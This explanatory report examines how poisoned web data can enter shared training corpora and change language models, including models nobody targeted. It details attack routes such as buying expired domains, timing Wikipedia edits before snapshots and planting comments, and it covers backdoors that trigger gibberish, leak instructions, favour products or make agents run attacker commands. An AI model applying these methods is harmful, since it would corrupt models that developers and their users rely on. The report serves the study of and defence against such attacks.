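# Poisoning shared AI training data: how attacks on one party's models can reach civilian and allied ones

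## What is data poisoning, and why can it harm models nobody aimed at?

Data poisoning means deliberately planting or altering data so that an AI model trained on it behaves as the attacker wants. Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, learn from enormous amounts of text, most of it from the public web. Anyone can publish on the web, so an attacker doesn't need access to the developer's computers.

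A hypothetical case shows how data poisoning can harm a third party. A state wants to spoil a rival army's medical supplies and believes that the army plans its logistics with a language model. It publishes several hundred web pages that give the wrong storage temperature for a common vaccine. A public web archive collects the pages, the army's contractor trains a model on the archive, and the model learns the wrong temperature. A hospital in an uninvolved country uses a different company's language model, which was trained on the same archive. When a pharmacist there asks how cold to keep the vaccine, the model gives the same wrong temperature.

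The hospital has suffered collateral contamination, which is harm from poisoned data to a model that the poisoner did not aim at. This can happen because developers with different customers draw on a data commons, public material that many of them train on and none controls. In *Data Poisoning Primer*, a memorandum from Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, Hershkovitz (2026) calls poisoning a practical method of attack. Yet in his stage-by-stage review of training, he writes that such attacks remain "largely theoretical" in deployed language models. Both claims can be right, because researchers have demonstrated many of the steps separately, in experiments.

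### How a model gets its data

Companies seldom publish how they build their training data, but the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, does. Its paper *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives document counts for nearly every step in making the Olmo 3 family of models, so Olmo 3 is a good worked example.

The process starts with a crawler, a program that visits web addresses and saves the pages it finds. Common Crawl, a non-profit, runs one and releases a new archive for free roughly every month. According to its *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026), the August release holds 2.14 billion pages from 40.2 million hosts, gathered within two weeks. It includes 0.7 billion addresses that the crawler had never visited before, so a large amount of new material enters at once. Common Crawl announced that the October release held 2.16 billion pages.

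The crawler saves less of a page than a visitor sees. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* that Common Crawl stores each page as the server first sends it, before any scripts run. That version usually includes readers' comments, but most automated advertising loads later and never reaches the archive.

Data curation then turns the raw pages into a training corpus by extracting their text, filtering it and removing duplicates. The Olmo team began with 104 Common Crawl archives, with a cut-off at the end of 2024. They used a program to extract the readable text from the web code, though for some archives they took text that an earlier project, DCLM, had extracted. This gave them 252.6 billion documents. They then used simple rules to remove pages that came from blocklisted addresses, were too short or too long,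 were full of symbols or repetition, or were not in English. About 15% remained, or 38.8 billion. Removing exact copies, near copies and long repeated passages reduced the total to 9.7 billion.

A classifier, a small program trained on examples of good and poor text, scored the remaining documents. The team used the scores to decide how often the model would see each one. In one illustration of the method, the worst-scoring 40% drops out and the best 5% appears seven times. This could exclude a poisoner's page if it reads poorly, but a false page that reads like a good one could appear in training several times. The finished mix contained 3.15 billion web documents, about one for every eighty that came in. Much of the reduction came from removing duplicates, so an original page's chance of being kept is not one in eighty.

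None of these steps checks whether a page is true. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, tested this kind of filtering on code from Poison Fountain, a service that feeds deliberately faulty material to AI crawlers. Two thirds of the samples contained invented facts, misused functions or broken logic. A public curation pipeline for code let through 93.6% of the samples, compared with 95.0% of genuine code. Similar filters would probably let through a tidy page with the wrong vaccine temperature.

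Next comes pretraining, in which the model learns to predict each token (a word or a piece of one) in the corpus from the tokens before it. Olmo 3 trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens in this stage, and then on 100 billion tokens of selected material. Over a fifth of the selected material came from the higher-scoring part of Common Crawl, so a model can train on the same web page in both stages.

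Post-training then turns the pretrained model into an assistant. Developers show it example answers, teach it to prefer better answers to worse ones, and reward it for solving tasks. This stage uses much less data than pretraining, so the data are easier to check. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) give this as a reason to study poison in pretraining. They say that companies often vet their post-training data by hand, while the pretraining corpus is too large for anyone to verify.

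A finished model can still take in new text. Many assistants search the web while answering, and the pages they read affect that answer but don't change the model itself.

### Crawls, snapshots and lists of links

Shared data sources differ in how much they change after publication, which affects who receives poisoned data. Web crawls supply most of the data. Common Crawl, for example, accounts for 76% of the tokens in Olmo 3's pretraining mix. Once a crawl archive is published, everyone who downloads it gets the same pages, including any poisoned ones.

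Volunteers edit Wikipedia and similar sites continuously, but developers get them as snapshots, which are copies of the whole site at one moment. The Wikipedia snapshot in Olmo 3 dates from March 2023, so a false edit captured in it would still have been in the training data when the model was released in late 2025, even if volunteers had corrected the page by April 2023. Wikipedia and its sister project Wikibooks make up only 0.04% of Olmo 3's tokens, but Zhang, Rando and colleagues note that Wikipedia goes into virtually all pretraining mixes and that developers often give it extra weight.

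Some datasets, especially of images, are only lists of web addresses, and each developer downloads the contents separately. If the owner of an address lets it lapse, someone else can buy it and change the content. Two developers who use the same list in different months may then train on different data. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) presents attacks that exploit this, as well as attacks that exploit the timing of Wikipedia-style snapshots.

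### What a poisoner may want

Graf and colleagues separate attackers who want to reach people through a model from those who want to damage the model itself. Their techniques overlap, and the usual terms for attacks are based on the behaviour the attacker plants.

A backdoor is planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, such as an odd string of characters. Zhang, Rando and colleagues tried to plant three backdoors, one to make the model produce gibberish, one to make it repeat confidential text from its instructions, and one to make it comply with a harmful request. In the gibberish experiment, poisoned and clean models were indistinguishable without the trigger. A developer who does not know the trigger could test such a model at length and find nothing wrong.

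Belief manipulation poisons a model so that it favours a claim or a product whenever the subject comes up. It needs no trigger, so anyone who asks about the subject can get the planted answer. The same experiments tested whether poisoning could make models prefer HP printers to Epson ones and state that the Yangtze is longer than the Nile.

An attacker may also want the model to work badly in general. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) calls this availability poisoning in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, and defines it as indiscriminate damage to performance. It is usually the easiest kind of poisoning to notice, because the model's scores on ordinary tests fall.

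Belief manipulation looks the most worrying of these for bystanders, because the hospital's model would give the wrong vaccine temperature to everyone who asks. A backdoor in that model would most likely go unused, since no pharmacist has reason to type the trigger.

Retrieval contamination can produce the same wrong answer as poisoning. It happens when a model reads false content on the web while answering, without having trained on it. NIST distinguishes the two by whether the attacker controls the training data or the documents that a system reads as it runs. Hershkovitz uses "poisoning" more broadly, to include attacks on the sources that models consult. The narrower usage is more practical because the two problems need different fixes. Once a false page is gone from the web and the search index, the model's next answer can be correct. But an error learned in pretraining stays in the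 model, and Graf and colleagues warn that removing it may require retraining from scratch.

The other is plain error. A blogger who mistypes the temperature harms a model in the same way as the hostile state, though less thoroughly. Poisoning differs from error in intent, which no filter can detect from the text. The difference would matter to a court or a foreign ministry, but hardly to the hospital.

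### Lohn's poisoned well

Attacks on training data are older than chatbots. NIST dates the first known one to 2006, against software that generated signatures for detecting computer worms. *Poison in the Well* (Lohn, 2021), published that June by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University, was an early policy paper on the idea that an attack on shared material would spread to everyone who used it.

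Lohn began with Heartbleed, a flaw in a free encryption tool that a handful of volunteers maintained. When researchers disclosed it in 2014, at least 44 of the 100 most popular websites were vulnerable. Heartbleed was an accident, but Lohn also listed deliberate cases, including a popular code library whose new maintainer altered it to steal Bitcoin. Machine learning developers, he argued, relied on shared resources in the same way, with even more trust. They used the same datasets, pretrained models and code libraries, and most of them could not check these for tampering. A data collector working for a foreign intelligence service might label pictures of fighter jets as passenger jets, and every system trained on the collection could learn the mistake. Pretrained models worried him more, since a developer who downloads one may never see the data used to train it.

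Lohn made ten recommendations to the US government. Half concerned understanding the risk, such as paying researchers to find attacks first or keeping verified copies of the most critical datasets, models and libraries. The others included detection contests, teams that practise attacks, and grants for tedious security repairs. He also wanted the United States to open an international dialogue on which shared resources should be off-limits. He suggested starting with datasets and models for self-driving cars, because weakening them "primarily endangers civilians". His reasons were partly about US self-interest, since a country that relied heavily on AI had much to lose, and agreed limits might deter some attackers and justify a hard response to the rest. He also advised Washington against aggressive acts that would drive rival nations off the shared platforms.

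The brief came out more than a year before ChatGPT. Its examples are mostly labelled image collections and code libraries, whereas today's concern is text from the open web. Lohn argued largely by analogy with software attacks and conceded that nobody could say exactly how serious the risk was.

The analogy is also imperfect because a flaw in a code library arrives intact in every product that includes the library, whereas developers filter poisoned text, mix it with trillions of other tokens and partly overwrite its effects with later training. Each developer does this a little differently, so whether the poison affects every model trained on it depends on how each developer processes the data and trains the model.

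### From a planted page to a bystander's model

Graf and colleagues turned the early part of that journey into a calculation. For a given way of planting text and a given curation pipeline, they estimate the inclusion probability, the chance that planted content ends up in a finished corpus, as a product:

P(included) = P(injectable) × P(captured, if injectable) × P(not filtered, if captured)

"Injectable" means that an outsider can place text on the page at all, and "captured" that the text appears in what the crawler and the extraction program produce. The formula stops at the corpus. For poison to harm someone at whom nobody aimed, five things have to happen:

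1. The poison gets in. Someone places it where a crawl, a snapshot or a list of links will pick it up.
2. It survives curation.
3. It changes what a model does, and the change outlasts post-training.
4. It reaches a model other than the target, either because both developers used the same data or because one of them built on a model that was already poisoned.
5. It matters there. Somebody relies on the affected answer and no other check catches the mistake.

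A chain like this tends to make harm less likely than any single step suggests. If each step had an even chance and the steps were independent, all of them would happen about three times in a hundred. Those odds are made up, and independence is doubtful. The Olmo team's filtering closely follows DCLM's, so a page that passes one pipeline has a better than average chance of passing the other. Poison that has entered one developer's corpus is therefore more likely to reach the next than it would be if the steps were independent.

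Graf and colleagues also tested the steps in this chain separately. They estimated inclusion in training data by inserting text into saved copies of web pages, because live tests could have harmed real sites. In a separate experiment, they measured the effect on behaviour by training small models on controlled amounts of poisoned data. They did not trace a planted page from the open web into a working model, let alone into a second one.

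Poisoned data can harm other models even if the attack on the intended target fails. In the invented case, the army's contractor might screen its data heavily, or check every medical figure against a manual, and avoid harm. The hospital's supplier, which has less money and no reason to think of itself as anyone's enemy, might use a public corpus without checking it.

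## Can an outsider get poisoned data into shared corpora?

To harm a bystander, an attacker must first get poisoned data into the shared corpus and past the filters. For a long time, most researchers assumed that the attacker could already change the training data, and studied the effect on the model. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* examines whether an outsider could make that change, and describes two ways to do it, one through lists of links and one through Wikipedia.

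### Buying an expired address

Some image datasets are only lists of links, with each entry pairing a picture's web address with a caption. Curators publish lists because distributing the pictures would raise storage, privacy and copyright problems. Whoever controls an address can change the picture there after the list is published, while the caption stays the same.

Carlini and colleagues call the resulting attack split-view poisoning, because the curator saw one picture and later downloaders get another. In the version they studied, the attacker buys expired domain names, such as example.org, and gains control of every web address under them.

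In May and August 2022, the team looked up every domain listed in ten datasets and counted a domain as expired if all the lookups failed. They then checked which expired domains were for sale and what share of the pictures was hosted on domains that $1,000 could buy.

| Dataset | Released | Pictures listed (millions) | On expired domains | Buyable for $1,000 (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2,323 | 0.29% | 0.01% |
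| LAION-2B-multi | 2022 | 2,266 | 0.55% | 0.02% |
| LAION-1B-nolang | 2022 | 1,272 | 0.37% | 0.02% |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 | 1.51% | 0.10% |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 | 0.71% | 0.05% |
| Conceptual 12M | 2021 | 12 | 1.19% | 0.12% |
| CC-3M | 2018 | 3.3 | 1.04% | 0.08% |
| VGG Face | 2015 | 2.6 | 3.70% | 0.17% |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 0.10 | 4.51% | 0.61% |
| PubFig | 2010 | 0.06 | 6.48% | 0.32% |

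VGG Face, FaceScrub and PubFig pair faces with names, and the rest pair pictures with captions. Older lists tend to have more expired domains, but new ones can have them too. COYO-700M came out during the team's study, and they checked it that day. It had taken nearly a year to compile, and $1,000 would already have bought enough expired domains to control 0.1% of its pictures.

The paper's best-known figure is a lower price, $60 a year, which in 2023 would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M. For LAION-400M, that is about 41,000 images.

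Carlini and colleagues measured how many downloads an attacker could poison this way, without poisoning any themselves. They bought six expired domains from each dataset, answered every request for a picture with a "not found" error, and logged the requests for a year. About 15 million requests arrived each month, most of them unrelated to the datasets, so the team counted a download only when a single IP address requested at least 90% of a dataset's pictures on their domains and those pictures made up at least half of its requests to the domains. By this strict count, they could have poisoned more than 800 downloads. People still downloaded CC-3M, by then four years old, at least 29 times a month.

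They tested the effect on a private copy of LAION-400M. An attacker cannot edit the captions, so the team picked addresses that could be bought and whose captions already contained a chosen word, such as "apple". In their copy, they replaced the pictures at 1,000 of these addresses, 0.00025% of the list, with the same unrelated picture. An image model trained on this copy gave the picture the false label for 60% of the targets. When they instead used captions that the dataset marked as unsafe, a content filter misjudged about 90% of the chosen harmless pictures.

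The team also looked for signs that someone had already done this. In CC-3M they found one suspicious domain, which belonged to a reseller who served an advertisement in place of every picture. In LAION-400M, about 4.2 million of the 5.6 million domains hosted at least one picture that had changed by August 2022. None of the few thousand domains they sampled looked malicious, but with so many pictures changing for ordinary reasons, a small attack would be easy to miss.

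When the paper appeared at a security conference in 2024, its reviewers objected that the attack works only where standard integrity checks, which compare each downloaded file with a digital fingerprint of the original, are missing. The team replied that every large dataset of the past decade lacked this protection, and that three more had come out without it since they first published. FaceScrub and PubFig did have fingerprints, but most of the programs people used to download these datasets did not check the fingerprints. The team has the better argument about whether an outsider can get in, because integrity checks stop few attackers if they are rarely used.

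### Editing a wiki just before a snapshot

Wikipedia does not allow developers to crawl the live site, so a false edit reaches them only if a snapshot captures it. A snapshot is unlikely to capture an edit made at a random time, because volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes. Carlini and colleagues describe an attack they call frontrunning, in which the attacker makes the edit shortly before the snapshot so that the correction comes too late.

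In 2022 the English Wikipedia produced a snapshot twice a month. Each took nearly a day, and the software copied the articles in a predictable order. From past snapshots, the researchers could predict when the software would reach a given article, usually to within half an hour. They also found, from 18 months of edit history, that about 32% of the edits volunteers undid had stayed up for more than an hour.

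Combining the two, they estimated that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of articles. Since nobody could edit millions of articles in a day unnoticed, this is better read as a success rate of roughly one edit in fifteen. The estimate may be too low because they counted an edit only if it came before the earliest moment the software could have copied the article and lasted past the latest such moment, and they allowed only one attempt per article. It may be too high because it leaves out Wikipedia's limits on rapid editing and its bans on abusive users, and because the researchers chose the best timing with hindsight. They made no edits, so the estimate doesn't show how volunteers would respond to a real campaign.

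Smaller Wikipedia communities were often more exposed. Of 35 other language editions, 22 were easier to poison than the English one, and the estimated share of articles that could be poisoned ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%. Developers also rely more on Wikipedia in languages with less other text.

### Are these openings still there?

Both sets of numbers are out of date, the Wikipedia estimate more so. Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia, used to copy its database twice a month. Its download page now lists monthly snapshots and tells users to replace the old text files with a new kind of export. Wikimedia Enterprise also offers companies copies on a schedule they choose, or a stream of every change as it happens, according to its *hugging face dataset* page. The 6.5% estimate depended on how the old software worked, so it may not hold for the new exports. Any fixed copy still preserves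 whatever an article contained when the copy was made, but an attacker can no longer count on every developer having the same copy.

Datasets are still commonly distributed as lists of links. LAION, the research non-profit behind four of the ten datasets, explains in *Questions, answered* that its datasets are indexes and that users must download the pictures themselves. By LAION's count, Re-LAION-5B, the revised edition of its largest collection, contains 5.5 billion links. LAION's *Open by default* describes a newer collection with 1.3 billion video links. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) explains that CommonPool, another large collection, also consists of links.

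People still download from old lists, too. *Theia* (2026) used the links in a labelled image dataset to download 100,000 of its pictures, and had to work around many dead ones. Its software checked that each file was complete and was not an error page. An intact picture from a domain's new owner would pass that check. LAION-400M is also losing working links, according to *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025), which labelled the people in it.

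This attack now works in fewer cases than it did. After Carlini and colleagues contacted the curators, six of the ten datasets came with fingerprints of the pictures, and heise online's *RE-LAION-5B* reports that the revised list has them too. An attacker could still exploit any list without fingerprints, or any user who doesn't check them. The $60 price depended on which domains were for sale in 2022 and what they cost a year later.

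### Planting comments on other people's pages

Lists and snapshots help an attacker by showing in advance which pages developers will use. Most text for language models comes from general web crawls, which have no such list. Graf and colleagues therefore studied an attacker who spreads text widely and hopes that some of it ends up in the training data. Their attacker has no inside knowledge, owns none of the websites, and uses ordinary automation software to post comments under articles and blog posts.

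Their estimates for the three factors in the inclusion formula (injectable, captured and not filtered) multiply to a small number:

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

The researchers found signs of a comment system on 3.4% of 181,857 pages in a Common Crawl archive from December 2025.

To get the second, they replaced real comments in saved pages with planted questions and answers averaging 37.5 words. They then extracted the text with a program that the Olmo team also used, and it kept 71.9% of the planted comments. Extraction programs are designed to keep a page's main content and discard its menus, and they evidently treat most comments as content.

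The researchers got the third number by running the pages through the filters behind Dolma 3, the corpus on which the Olmo team trained Olmo 3. Simple rules let through 28.8% of the pages, language checks let through 40.4% of those, and the quality classifier let through 47.1% of what remained, leaving 5.5% of the original pages.

The filters assess whole pages, so whether a planted comment gets through depends mostly on the article above it. Pages with their original comments survived 7.2% of the time, not much more often than pages with planted ones. The researchers also had a language model revise the comments over several rounds to help them past the filters, but this did not significantly improve survival. Removing duplicate pages made no difference, because each copy of a comment is on a different page. The Olmo team also removes long repeated passages, which might catch longer comments.

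The paper's introduction gives the inclusion probability as 0.15%, but multiplying the probabilities for the separate stages gives 0.13%. At that lower rate, an attacker would have to target roughly 190,000 pages for 250 poisoned documents to survive. Graf and colleagues chose 250 because earlier experiments had planted backdoors with that many documents. They consider that many attempts feasible with automated commenting.

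The figure of 190,000 counts crawled pages, not comments, and more than 96% of those pages have nowhere to comment. For an attacker who skipped them, only the second and third factors would apply, which together give about 4%. On that basis, about 6,300 successful comments would be enough if the crawler visited the pages afterwards.

Many of those comments would require an account, though. In a larger count of 372,883 pages with comment systems, the researchers found that only 84,429 (23%) accepted posts without one. If the 3.4% includes both kinds of page, as their description suggests, an attacker without accounts would have an inclusion probability of about 0.03% and would need about 820,000 crawled pages instead of 190,000.

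Graf and colleagues compare their result of 0.13% with Wikipedia, which supplies 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3. Comments could therefore reach about twice as many documents as Wikipedia supplies. The comparison indicates how large this route is, but it overstates the threat from comments. To reach 0.13%, an attacker would have to comment on every page that allows it, or about 73 million pages in a crawl the size of Common Crawl's August 2026 release. Each page would then contain a few dozen planted words, whereas a wiki edit can rewrite an entire article.

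Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training. Graf and colleagues tested this on pages that had passed the filters. Strings of random characters survived in about 1% of documents, trigger words in about 7%, and claims that one brand was better than another in 65%. Rewriting therefore seems to remove much of the text that backdoors depend on but leave most of the belief manipulation, which is the greater danger to bystanders.

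### Why advertisements fail

Buying advertisements doesn't appear to be a way to get poisoned text into Common Crawl, even though anyone can pay to place text on other people's websites. Graf and colleagues examined over a million advertising slots on 330,567 pages in Common Crawl and found no text advertisements. In 92.9% of the slots, they found only an empty placeholder, because the crawler doesn't run the scripts that load the advertisement.

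Some other crawlers do, so the researchers revisited 10,000 pages with software that behaves like a full browser. Most slots now filled, but 75.9% of them held a frame from another website, whose contents the browser keeps separate from the page's own text. About 5.6% contained text within the page. On inspection, this text was either Google's automatic topic suggestions or stray code, none of it from an advertiser.

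The result covers only advertisements that outside networks place automatically. Sponsored articles and other material that a publisher adds directly to the page could well reach a crawler, but the publisher would have to accept each one, which makes them hard to use on a large scale.

Propagandists have run into the same technical barrier. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), examined Glassbridge, a group of Chinese public relations firms that spread state media under other names. Common Crawl had indexed many of their websites, but the sites use scripts to load articles, and the archived pages that the lab checked contained no article text. Press releases on the same sites did not depend on scripts and were readable in the archive.

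### How far can the estimate be trusted?

The 3.4% is probably the weakest of the three numbers. It counts pages that appear to have a comment system, but posting to one may still fail. Graf and colleagues posted real comments only to test sites on their own machines. Those sites ran WordPress, which 85% of the pages with comments use, and its default settings allowed anonymous posts. Live sites often have spam filters, moderators and posting limits, which can't be seen in a saved page. The researchers acknowledge that they may therefore have overestimated how many pages an attacker could post to. If nine in ten comments failed, an attacker would need to submit about 63,000 to get 6,300 published. Automation would still make that possible, but a campaign of that size is more likely to be noticed.

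The 5.5% comes from a single curation pipeline, and pipelines differ widely. Zhang and colleagues, who tested Poison Fountain's faulty code, also ran its text through their own reproductions of the public FineWeb, C4 and DCLM pipelines. For comparison, they used unfiltered pages from Common Crawl and genuine technical documentation.

| Share that survived | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
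| Poison Fountain text | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Unfiltered Common Crawl pages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |
| Genuine technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |

The same poisoned text was about 500 times as likely to pass C4's filters as DCLM's. It passed FineWeb's and C4's filters more often than ordinary crawled pages did, largely because only 28% of those pages were in English. Most of the removals came from a rule that most words must contain a letter, which technical writing often breaks. The rule removed genuine documentation even more often than the poisoned text, and none of the three pipelines removed a text for being false.

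In another test, Zhang and colleagues filled pages with machine-made nonsense, and 91.9% of the pages survived FineWeb's filtering. When they removed the full stops from the ends of paragraphs, 16.4% survived. They also tested poisoned examples from three published attacks, and the survival rates were within 6.4 percentage points of those for clean versions of the same texts.

A strict pipeline can still protect a developer even if it can't recognise poison. DCLM kept only 1.2% of the pages that FineWeb had already accepted, so it discards nearly all poison along with nearly everything else. The proportion of poison stays about the same, but the number of poisoned documents falls, and the 250-document result suggests that the number matters more than the proportion for backdoors. So the army's contractor and the hospital's supplier could start from the same crawl and end up with very different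 numbers of poisoned documents.

Even less is known about the pipelines of the leading AI companies. Graf and colleagues warn that these companies' crawlers may visit different sites, return at different intervals and filter differently. Zhang and colleagues point out that commercial crawler operators don't publish what they fetch or store. Nobody appears to have published a replication or rebuttal of the 0.13% figure since the paper came out in July 2026.

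### Planted pages in real archives

A few measurements of real material exist, from websites whose owners planted the text themselves. The first factor in the formula is 1 for these pages, because the owners don't need anyone's permission to publish.

Zhang and colleagues looked for output from Poison Fountain and from crawler tarpits, programs that waste a crawler's time by leading it through endless generated pages. They checked eight sites that Reddit users had identified. Between January and June 2026, Common Crawl stored 564 different documents from three of them: 495 from a tarpit called Nepenthes, 55 from one that a blogger had built and 14 from Poison Fountain. It stored no planted text from the other five. One of those blocked AI crawlers, and another loaded its text by script.

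The researchers then searched part of the released FineWeb corpus. Of the three sites, only the Nepenthes maze had been in Common Crawl early enough to be included. They scanned the FineWeb documents from two crawls, over 443 million in total, and found one of the 36 maze pages that Common Crawl had captured in those crawls. Their reproduction of the pipeline had kept 3% of archived maze pages, and at that rate about one of the 36 would survive. A single page is weak evidence, but it shows that planted text can get from a live website into a corpus that developers use. It also suggests that tests on copied pipelines can be roughly right about the real ones.

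Larger operations get more pages archived. Pravda, a network of pro-Kremlin websites, had 37 English-language articles in Common Crawl in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later, according to DFRLab. The lab attributes this partly to how the sites guide crawlers to their pages. But an archived page may never reach a model. Common Crawl also saved nearly 10,000 pages from another Russian operation, Reliable Russian News, during 2023. The lab gave a large Meta model from 2024 the openings of articles from that site, and the model did not complete them. This does not prove that Meta filtered the articles out, because the model may have been trained on them without memorising them.

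The state in the vaccine example would also publish on its own websites. Suppose it puts up 300 pages, Common Crawl saves them all, and they pass the filters at the same rates as the unfiltered pages in the table. About 26 would pass FineWeb's filters, about 46 would pass C4's, and probably no more than one or two would pass DCLM's. Pages in fluent English would probably do better, since most of the unfiltered pages were in other languages.

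## How much poison does it take to change a model?

The few dozen vaccine pages discussed above might survive filtering. Whether they can change a model depends on which matters more, the number of poisoned documents or their share of the training data. Earlier studies of pretraining assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed share. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) argued in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* that the number matters more, and that 250 documents are enough to plant one simple backdoor.

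### The 250-document experiment

The team, which included researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic, trained models from scratch in four sizes, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The team used about 20 tokens of training text per parameter, a common rule of thumb for getting the best model from a fixed amount of computing. The largest models were therefore trained on 260 billion tokens, over 20 times as many as the smallest. For the two smallest sizes, the team also tried half and double the usual amount of text.

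The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training text. Each document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then a run of random tokens. This was meant to create a backdoor that makes the model write gibberish when it sees the trigger phrase. They trained three models for each combination of settings, for 72 models in total.

The researchers tested each model by having it continue passages with and without the trigger, then comparing the perplexity of the continuations. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to a language model. They counted a rise of more than 50 as a success because the text was then noticeably degraded. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. Large and small models learned the backdoor after training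 on similar numbers of poisoned documents, although the large models had trained on far more clean text by then.

The team then tried to make a half-trained public model with 6.9 billion parameters switch from English to German. They varied the poison rate from 0.1% to 5%, and success again followed the number of poisoned examples the model had been trained on. Poison worked less efficiently when they packed many examples into the same training step, but pages scattered across the web are unlikely to be grouped that way.

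Fine-tuning, the part of post-training that uses example answers, gave similar results. For one set of runs, in which OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo learned to switch to German, Souly and colleagues fitted this formula:

success rate ≈ (2/n)^(0.9^β)

Here n is the number of training examples and β is the number of poisoned ones. According to the formula, increasing the training set from 1,000 to 100,000 examples raises the number of poisoned examples needed for a given success rate by only about five. The researchers warn that other formulas could fit the same data, so the general pattern is more reliable than the exact numbers.

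### Why a count differs from a rate

If an attack needs a fixed share of the training data, such as the 0.1% that Zhang, Rando and colleagues mainly used in their 2024 experiments, the attacker has to plant more text whenever developers enlarge the corpus. If it needs a fixed number of documents, such as 250, a larger corpus does not make the attack harder in this way, and may make it easier, because the corpus draws on more pages where someone could plant text.

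The table compares the two, using the average length of the poisoned documents in the 2025 experiments, 1,680 tokens.

| Training text | 250 documents as a share of it | Documents needed for a 0.1% rate |
|---|---|---|
| 12 billion tokens (600-million-parameter model) | 0.0035% | 7,100 |
| 260 billion tokens (13-billion-parameter model) | 0.00016% | 155,000 |
| 5.9 trillion tokens (Olmo 3) | 0.000007% | 3.5 million |

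The last row is an extrapolation, because nobody has reported planting 250 documents in a corpus as large as Olmo 3's. If 250 documents are also enough at that size, an attacker would need only 1/14,000 of what poisoning 0.1% of the corpus would require.

The 2024 results are compatible with a fixed count of poisoned documents. Zhang, Rando and colleagues trained all their models on the same 100 billion tokens, so each poisoning rate corresponds to a fixed amount of poison. Their gibberish backdoor clearly worked at rates of 0.001% (a million tokens) and above, but not at 0.0001% (100,000 tokens). In the 2025 experiments, 100 documents (168,000 tokens) failed and 250 documents (420,000 tokens) succeeded, so the threshold falls within the same range. The match is loose because the 2024 team built its documents differently and tested its models after post-training.

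Extra clean text does little to dilute the poison's effect. Souly and colleagues point out that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset the dilution. Another likely reason is that clean text almost never contains the trigger, so it doesn't contradict what the model learned from the poison.

Adding clean data sometimes makes the poison more effective. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed a model with 8 billion parameters to answer only in German, then had it write 5,000 lists of numbers in reply to requests from a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, and a second copy of the model fine-tuned on them never answered in German. The team then added 100,000 lists that the first copy had written without the instruction, for users with other names or no name. With these included, the fine-tuned model gave German answers to 72%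 of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none that didn't.

The proposed explanation is that the poisoned lists always combine the task with the name, so a model trained only on them can't tell which of the two goes with the hidden trait. The clean lists show the same task without the name or the trait, which leaves the name as the likely cause. The clean data had to resemble the poison closely, and unrelated data did not produce the effect. Most of a web corpus is unrelated to any given poison, so the result may not carry over to pretraining. But a developer who tests a suspicious batch by training on it alone could wrongly conclude that it is harmless.

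The rate still matters for an attacker who wants to make a model worse in general. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained small models on partly corrupted text and measured how much their perplexity on clean text rose. The relative rise, Δ, roughly followed a power law in the poison rate, ε:

Δ ≈ C × ε^a

The values of C and a changed with the model's size and the length of its training. If a were 1, cutting the poison rate to a tenth would cut the damage to a tenth, and if a were 2, to a hundredth. The team proved that a is generally exactly 2 in smooth, well-behaved models of learning, but in their experiments it was not a whole number, which they attribute to rare examples in the data. With any of these values, the damage shrinks as the rate falls, so a few hundred poisoned documents among trillions of tokens would probably do no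 noticeable general harm. The poison rates in these experiments were higher than in studies of backdoors, so applying the law to such tiny rates is a guess.

### Which backdoors outlast further training?

A model usually goes through a lot of clean training after training on a poisoned page. To test the effect, Souly and colleagues gave the 6.9-billion-parameter model a backdoor that made it switch to German, then continued its pretraining on clean text for at least 1,700 steps. The backdoor weakened slowly. The speed depended on how they had mixed in the poison, though they could not work out why, and in one run the decline slowed over time. At first, phrases that resembled the trigger sometimes set off the backdoor too, but clean training soon stopped this, which makes the backdoor harder to find by chance.

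Post-training did more to remove the backdoor, which almost disappeared after the researchers showed the model German questions with English answers. This test favoured the defender because it trained the model directly against the planted behaviour. A developer who doesn't know what was planted can't choose the examples so well. The researchers say they have not demonstrated an attack that survives realistic post-training, and the 250-document figure comes from models that had only been through pretraining.

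In 2024, Zhang, Rando and colleagues tested whether the effects of poisoning survive later training, using models with up to 7 billion parameters. They poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data and then trained the models on clean example answers and clean preferences between answers.

| Planted behaviour | Survived post-training at 0.1%? | Tested at lower rates? |
|---|---|---|
| Gibberish after a trigger | Yes, for up to 100% of prompts | Yes, survived at 0.001% |
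| Repeating confidential instructions after a trigger | Yes | No |
| Favouring a product or a false claim, without a trigger | Yes | No |
| Complying with harmful requests after a trigger | No | No |

The 0.001% figure therefore applies only to the gibberish attack, the simplest of the four. The harmful-request backdoor did have some effect, since its trigger often made the models ramble incoherently. The researchers suspected that their models were not capable enough to learn the full behaviour.

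Two years later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted a more complicated backdoor in models that became agents, which carry out tasks by running commands on a computer. The backdoor made an agent run a command the attacker chose. The team pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned, then put them through three stages of clean post-training.

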